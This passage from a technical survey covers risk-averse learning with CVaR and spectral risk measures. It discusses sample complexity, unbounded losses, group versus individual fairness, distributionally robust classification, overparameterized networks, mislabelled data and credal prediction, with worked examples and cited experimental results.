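For the light-tailed population, the number of cases needed grows almost exactly in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)$, as expected if only the cases in the tail carry information. For the heavy-tailed population it grows faster, because the cases in the tail also differ more from one another. The growth is slower if the permitted error rises with the CVaR. For a standard error of 5 percent of the true value, the heavy-tailed population needs about 130 cases for the mean and 17,700 at level 0.99.

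Levy and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from independent random cases, some convex problem requires at least a multiple of $1/((1-\alpha)\varepsilon^2)$ cases to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest CVaR. For the mean, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ are enough. Their corrected batches reach the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so for convex, bounded losses a high level multiplies the number of cases needed by about $1/(1-\alpha)$, not the $1/(1-\alpha)^2$ that the simple uniform bound implies. Adaptive sampling does not remove this requirement, because it only revisits the hard cases in a training set more often, and a set of 1,000 cases still has only ten in its worst hundredth.

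### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error and cross-entropy have no upper limit, so bounds that assume one do not apply to them. For a single fixed model, Mehta and colleagues show that a bounded spectrum and slightly more than a finite variance are enough. If $\mathbb{E}|X|^p$ is finite for some $p > 2$, the mean squared error of the empirical spectral risk is at most

$$\frac{4\,w(1)^2}{n}\Big(\frac{p}{p-2}\Big)^2\big(\mathbb{E}|X|^p\big)^{2/p}.$$

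The typical error therefore still falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound becomes useless as $p$ approaches 2. It does not apply to a loss that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, although the CVaR of that loss is finite.

Learning a model is harder than evaluating one. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, assume only that losses are convex in the parameters and have finite variance, along with some regularity conditions. At each step, their method estimates the current loss distribution from one group of cases. It then shifts the parameters slightly in a random direction, measures the loss on a new case, and multiplies this loss by the weight for its estimated rank. The larger the result, the further the method moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Averaged over many random directions, these moves follow the downward slope of a slightly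 smoothed version of the spectral risk, without requiring the gradient of the loss.

With on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ cases, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest spectral risk on average. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth would take a hundred million times as much data. Most of this data requirement comes from not using gradients, since the comparable result for expected loss is already $\varepsilon^{-6}$. Holland and Haress point out several ways to improve the rate, and they used a faster version with gradients in their experiments. Because the guarantee concerns only the average result, they also propose training several models on separate parts of the data and choosing among them with an estimate of risk that a few extreme losses cannot dominate.

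Their theorem requires a spectrum without jumps, which excludes CVaR. For CVaR, gradient methods based on the minimisation formula need only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, even with heavy tails. A mixture of the mean and one CVaR, like CVaR alone, needs only one threshold, so an engineer who expects heavy tails and wants some weight on every loss has a practical reason to choose this mixture over a smoother spectrum.

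## What training with these measures changes

Minimising CVaR or a similar measure usually lowers a simple model's largest losses but raises its average loss. It often changes little for classifiers judged by their error rate, or for networks large enough to fit all their training data.

### Experiments with simple models

Fröhlich and Williamson used a linear model to compress MNIST images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 50 numbers and then reconstruct them. The loss was the squared reconstruction error. They trained on 6,000 images and tested on 54,000 others, repeating this 25 times with new random splits. Each run began at the ordinary solution and then minimised either CVaR at a level between 0.2 and 0.8, or a mixture of the mean and CVaR at level 0.7.

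All of these measures lowered the tail of the test losses. The average loss hardly rose at moderate levels, but CVaR at level 0.8 clearly raised it. The Gini coefficient of the losses fell as the level rose.

In a second experiment, they trained a digit classifier on classes of unequal size. The training set held 5,000 images of the most common digit and 826 of the rarest, while the test set held about the same number of each digit. They applied the risk measure to the mean losses of the ten classes and ran a logistic regression 50 times, changing which digits were rare. The risk measures made the accuracies of the ten digits more equal and slightly raised the average accuracy, which was close to 90 percent in every case.

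The average could improve because the mix of digits changed between training and testing. The rarest digit made up 3.5 percent of the training images but about 10 percent of the test images, a 2.9-fold increase. CVaR at any level above 0.65 covers an increase of that size, provided each class counts in proportion to its training share. CVaR training therefore minimized the worst expected loss over a set of distributions that included the test mix, while ordinary training minimized expected loss on the training mix alone.

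In a third experiment, a small network predicted wine quality scores from eleven measurements such as acidity and alcohol content. Although the training set held 1,279 red and 1,279 white wines, the mean error was higher for white wines. Over 50 runs, the risk measures narrowed the gap between the two mean errors but slightly raised their average. That average weights both colours equally, while 92 percent of the test wines were white, so it does not show how the error on a typical test wine changed.

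### Losses of groups and losses of individuals

For the digits and the wines, Fröhlich and Williamson followed a proposal that Williamson and Menon made in 2019 for fair classification. If $S$ is the group to which a random case belongs, the learner minimises

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(f,Z) \mid S]\big),$$

which is the CVaR of the groups' mean losses. According to *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if its mean loss is the same for every group.

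Applying CVaR to individual losses can give a very different result from applying it to group means. Suppose two groups have five people each. Predictor A's losses are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 10 in one group and 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 in the other, so its group means are 2.4 and 1.6. Predictor B has two losses of 3 in one group and one in the other, and its remaining losses are all 2, so its group means are 2.4 and 2.2. At level 0.5, CVaR over the groups is the larger mean, so A and B tie at 2.4. CVaR over the individuals is 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B. The group means obscure A's loss of 10 because they average it with four losses of at most 1.

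At any given level, CVaR over groups is never higher than CVaR over individuals, because every permitted reweighting of groups is also a permitted reweighting of their members. For the same reason, splitting a group never lowers the score. If the person with the loss of 10 becomes a separate group, A's score rises from 2.4 to 3.28, and if everyone becomes one, it reaches 3.4. This property is desirable because it prevents anyone from lowering the score by subdividing groups. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) reports Williamson and Menon's warning that non-convex fairness measures could be lowered this way.

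An engineer must know the groups to use the group version. Fröhlich and Williamson recommend individual losses when nobody knows the relevant groups, or when a regulator forbids decisions based on them. Liu and colleagues, whose bounds cover many risk measures at once, give the example of a minority that the data do not record. CVaR over individuals protects any such minority that is large enough, but it also protects "groups" that consist only of unlucky or mislabelled cases.

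Later methods combine the two levels. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses a dataset of nursery school applications to test choosing a predictor separately for families in convenient and inconvenient financial circumstances, based on an upper bound on each group's CVaR. One of the bounds it compared gave the lowest CVaR for both groups. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) nests three measures, one within each group, one across the groups of a class and one across classes. The choice of measure at each stage matters because, as *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) points out, risk measures, unlike expectations, are not additive. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) bounds the gap between sample and population risk for a family of measures that includes CVaR over groups.

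### Why a classifier may not change

People often judge a classifier only by its error rate. If it errs on a share $e$ of cases, its zero-one loss is 1 with probability $e$ and 0 otherwise. Any law-invariant coherent measure of that loss equals $\varphi(e)$, where $\varphi$ is the measure's fundamental function. Since $\varphi$ never decreases, a classifier with a higher error rate never has a lower risk under such a measure. CVaR at level 0.8 is 0.15 for an error rate of 3 percent and 0.5 for 10 percent. It is 1 for every error rate of 20 percent or more, so all classifiers in that range rank equally.

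Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that minimizing the worst-case error rate over a divergence ball also minimizes the ordinary error rate. An engineer who tunes a model's settings by its worst-case error rate therefore chooses the settings with the lowest ordinary error rate.

Training does not use zero-one loss, because it has no useful gradient. It uses a substitute such as cross-entropy, and there worst-case training does change the objective. At a solution the weighted gradients cancel:

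$$\sum_i q_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta) = 0.$$

Within a divergence ball, the worst weight $q_i$ is a non-decreasing function of the loss of case $i$ alone, so we can write $q_i = h(\ell_i)/n$. Let $G$ be a function with slope $h$. Then the gradient of $G(\ell_i)$ is $h(\ell_i)\nabla \ell_i$, and the same $\theta$ is a stationary point of ordinary training with the loss $G(\ell)$. Hu and colleagues call this new loss "steeper" because it gives more weight to cases with large losses.

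A steeper loss usually favours the same label but can change the model's confidence in it. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* gives an example in which one of two labels has probability 0.8 for some input. Expected cross-entropy is smallest when the model gives that label a probability of 0.8. If the learner counts only losses above a threshold of 0.5, as it does when it minimises CVaR with that threshold, the best prediction is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. The model still predicts the same label, but its lower confidence reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.93 when the other label is correct.

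Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, worst-case training has a solution that predicts the most probable label for every input, just as ordinary training does. A restricted model may learn a different decision boundary, which can be better or worse, but only because worst-case training minimises a different substitute for the error rate on the original distribution. Holland and Haress report that their spectral method made fewer classification errors than ordinary training on several benchmark datasets. This result is compatible with the theory but is not evidence of robustness to a changed distribution.

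In regression, by contrast, if squared error is the loss in both training and testing, making the training loss steeper can make the model robust as measured by squared error, but also very sensitive to outliers.

### Restricting the worst case to groups

Hu and colleagues blame part of the problem on the freedom to reweight every case separately. Their repair is to let only the shares of chosen groups change, such as classes, subcategories, or data collected at the same time and place. For a moderate chi-square ball, the objective becomes

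$$\bar r + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_s p_s (r_s - \bar r)^2},$$

where $p_s$ is the share of group $s$, $r_s$ its mean loss, $\bar r$ the overall mean and $\delta$ the size of the ball. This applies a coherent measure to group losses, as Williamson and Menon later did for fairness. It escapes the equivalence because the error rates of several groups can differ in more ways than a single error rate can.

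The experiments tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with 50 random splits of each. They used a Kullback–Leibler ball and allowed class proportions to change. The table gives mean test error rates in percent for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary error: ordinary training | Ordinary error: worst case over single cases | Ordinary error: worst case over classes | Worst class mix: ordinary training | Worst class mix: worst case over single cases | Worst class mix: worst case over classes |
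|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, reweighting single cases gave a higher ordinary error on all eight datasets and a higher error under the worst class mix on five. Reweighting classes gave the lowest error under the worst mix on seven datasets, though it usually raised the ordinary error. Class reweighting trained for the same kind of change that the test applied, so these results show its value only for an engineer who knows which class shares might change.

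### Networks that fit all their training data

When training brings every loss to zero, the weights of the cases no longer affect the minimum. In an earlier example with the losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$, a single parameter could not fit both cases, so the solution depended on the weights. If the model has a second parameter $\eta$ and the losses are $(\theta+\eta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-\eta+1)^2$, both are zero at $\theta = 0$ and $\eta = 1$. That point is the minimum for any positive weights.

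A model with more parameters than training cases can usually fit them perfectly in many ways. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, for linear models, weighting the cases does not change which of these fits gradient descent finds. With squared error, a gradient step on case $i$ moves the parameters in the direction of the input $x_i$, and the weight affects only the length of the step. The total change since the start of training is therefore always a linear combination of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If these inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the cases. Any method that brings the training loss to zero by gradient descent must end at that fit, even if it changes the weights at every step. This includes minimizing CVaR, because the mean of nonnegative losses cannot exceed their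 CVaR and so goes to zero with it.

With cross-entropy, the loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit, and their direction determines the predicted labels. If that direction settles and no case's weight shrinks to zero, it settles on the direction with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the weights are. For very wide neural networks trained with squared error, Zhai and colleagues show that the difference between the predictions from weighted and ordinary training vanishes as the width grows.

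They illustrated the result with a linear model trained on six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, equal total weight for both digits, and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worse digit all led to the same parameters. A small penalty on the size of the parameters made no difference, while one a hundred times larger did, but then the model no longer fitted its training data. Their theorem for wide networks shows the same for squared error: if the average training loss falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

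The models of Fröhlich and Williamson were too simple for these results to apply. Fifty numbers cannot reproduce every image exactly, and their digit classifier made errors on about a tenth of the test images. The results may also not apply to larger models if training stops early, and the proofs for wide networks assume that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but they cite two large comparisons from 2021 in which methods for changed distributions seldom beat ordinary training in realistic applications, even with early stopping.

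Three suggested options are to use more data, to start from a model pretrained on a large dataset, or to require wider margins for small groups. The first two can change the final fit because it depends on the data and the starting point. Dividing a class's scores by a constant widens its margin, while adding a constant affects only the course of training, not where it ends.

The third is to change the loss function. For a case with a large margin $m$, cross-entropy is about $e^{-m}$, so doubling the case's weight has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log 2$. This reduction becomes negligible relative to the margin as the margin grows. If the loss is $1/m^a$ instead, doubling the weight has the same effect as dividing the margin by $2^{1/a}$, however large the margin is.

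### Mislabelled cases

When a model does not fit all its training data, the cases with the largest losses may be errors in the data. Suppose 2 percent of training labels are wrong and the losses on those cases are larger than all the others. The mislabeled cases get 2 percent of the weight in the mean, 20 percent in CVaR at level 0.9, and all of it in CVaR at level 0.98.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 5,049 cases from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They minimised the mean loss, CVaR or the worst case over a chi-square ball, and measured accuracy overall and in the worst of four groups defined by race or sex. CVaR and the chi-square method were less accurate than ordinary training, both overall and in the worst group. Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training, even though the losses they minimised fell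 steadily.

The researchers then removed the 200 cases with the largest losses under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 cases were gone. Both risk-averse methods were accurate and stable on the remaining data. This alone is weak evidence about the effect of errors, because the procedure also removes difficult but correct cases. The researchers got stronger evidence by flipping 20 percent of the remaining labels at random, which made both risk-averse methods unstable again and much less accurate but only slightly hurt ordinary training.

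"DORO: Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization" proposes to repair risk-averse training by discarding the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the largest losses in each batch and applying the risk measure to the rest. The paper reports better accuracy and stability than without this filtering on COMPAS, photographs of celebrities and online comments.

The filter drops the largest losses, whether they come from wrong labels or rare disasters. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it drops A's loss of 10 and one of B's losses of 3. The CVaR of the remaining nine losses at level 0.8 is 2 for A and 3 for B, so A now ranks first. The filtered measure is no longer coherent, because its weights rise with the losses and then drop to zero for the largest. If A's loss of 10 came from a typing error, this is the right result. If it was real, the filter has removed the kind of loss that CVaR is meant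 to account for. An engineer cannot determine which is true from the losses alone and has to inspect the cases.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) uses the same kind of filter in a method that averages over possible distributions instead of taking the worst one, and analyses its convergence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the original algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and shows that it can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The theory behind the algorithm also gives weaker error bounds than robust statistics achieves under comparable assumptions.

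### Cases missing from the data

Reweighting can only emphasise cases that the training set contains. A proposal from October 2026, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, therefore adds caution when the model makes a prediction instead of during training. For a new input $x$, the method estimates the class probabilities $\hat p$ from similar training cases. It then considers every distribution $p$ with

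$$\text{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/a)}{e(x)},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $e(x)$ measures how much similar data there is, and $a$ sets how implausible a distribution may be. The less similar data there is, the larger this "credal set" becomes. The method chooses the prediction or action whose expected loss above a threshold is smallest in the worst case over the set. It sets that threshold by minimising Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR on a separate sample.

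Timo Löhr and colleagues compared the credal method with two ways of minimising CVaR, the adaptive sampling of Curi and colleagues and a method that minimises the CVaR of each batch. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on microscope images of tissue and corrupted the test images at five levels of severity. In the worst 1, 5 and 20 percent of cases, the credal method's average cross-entropy was equal to or lower than that of both alternatives, and its advantage grew as the corruption became more severe. Its mean loss was slightly higher on clean or mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

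However, a low CVaR of cross-entropy is not enough reason to recommend a classifier. As $a$ approaches 0, the method predicts equal probabilities for all classes whatever the image shows. Löhr and colleagues found that this did well on CVaR but lost much of the mean performance. Part of the advantage also comes from the loss function. The Brier score is a squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, and it never exceeds 2. Under this score, the gap did not widen much as the corruption increased.

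Another simulation models a hospital that must send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20, while admitting a healthy one incurs a loss of 8. Only about six of the 4,000 training cases are septic patients with unusual symptoms. The table gives results for the worst tenth of cases and for the average.

| Policy | CVaR of the cost at level 0.9 | Mean cost |
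|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, lowest expected cost | 10.2 | 1.63 |
| Credal method | 6.7 | 1.97 |
| Intensive care for everyone | 8.0 | 5.8 |

Applying the same CVaR rule to a single estimated distribution also lowered the tail cost, but it sent nearly everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the mean cost.

The researchers then varied the number of unusual septic patients in the training data. Minimising CVaR on each batch avoided the worst errors whenever the data included some of these patients, but did as badly as ordinary training when there were none. The new credal method's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 as the number of these patients ranged from 0 to 120. With 30 of them, ordinary training's CVaR improved to 7.4, and a credal set built from ten separately trained networks reached 6.36, slightly better than the new method's 6.49.
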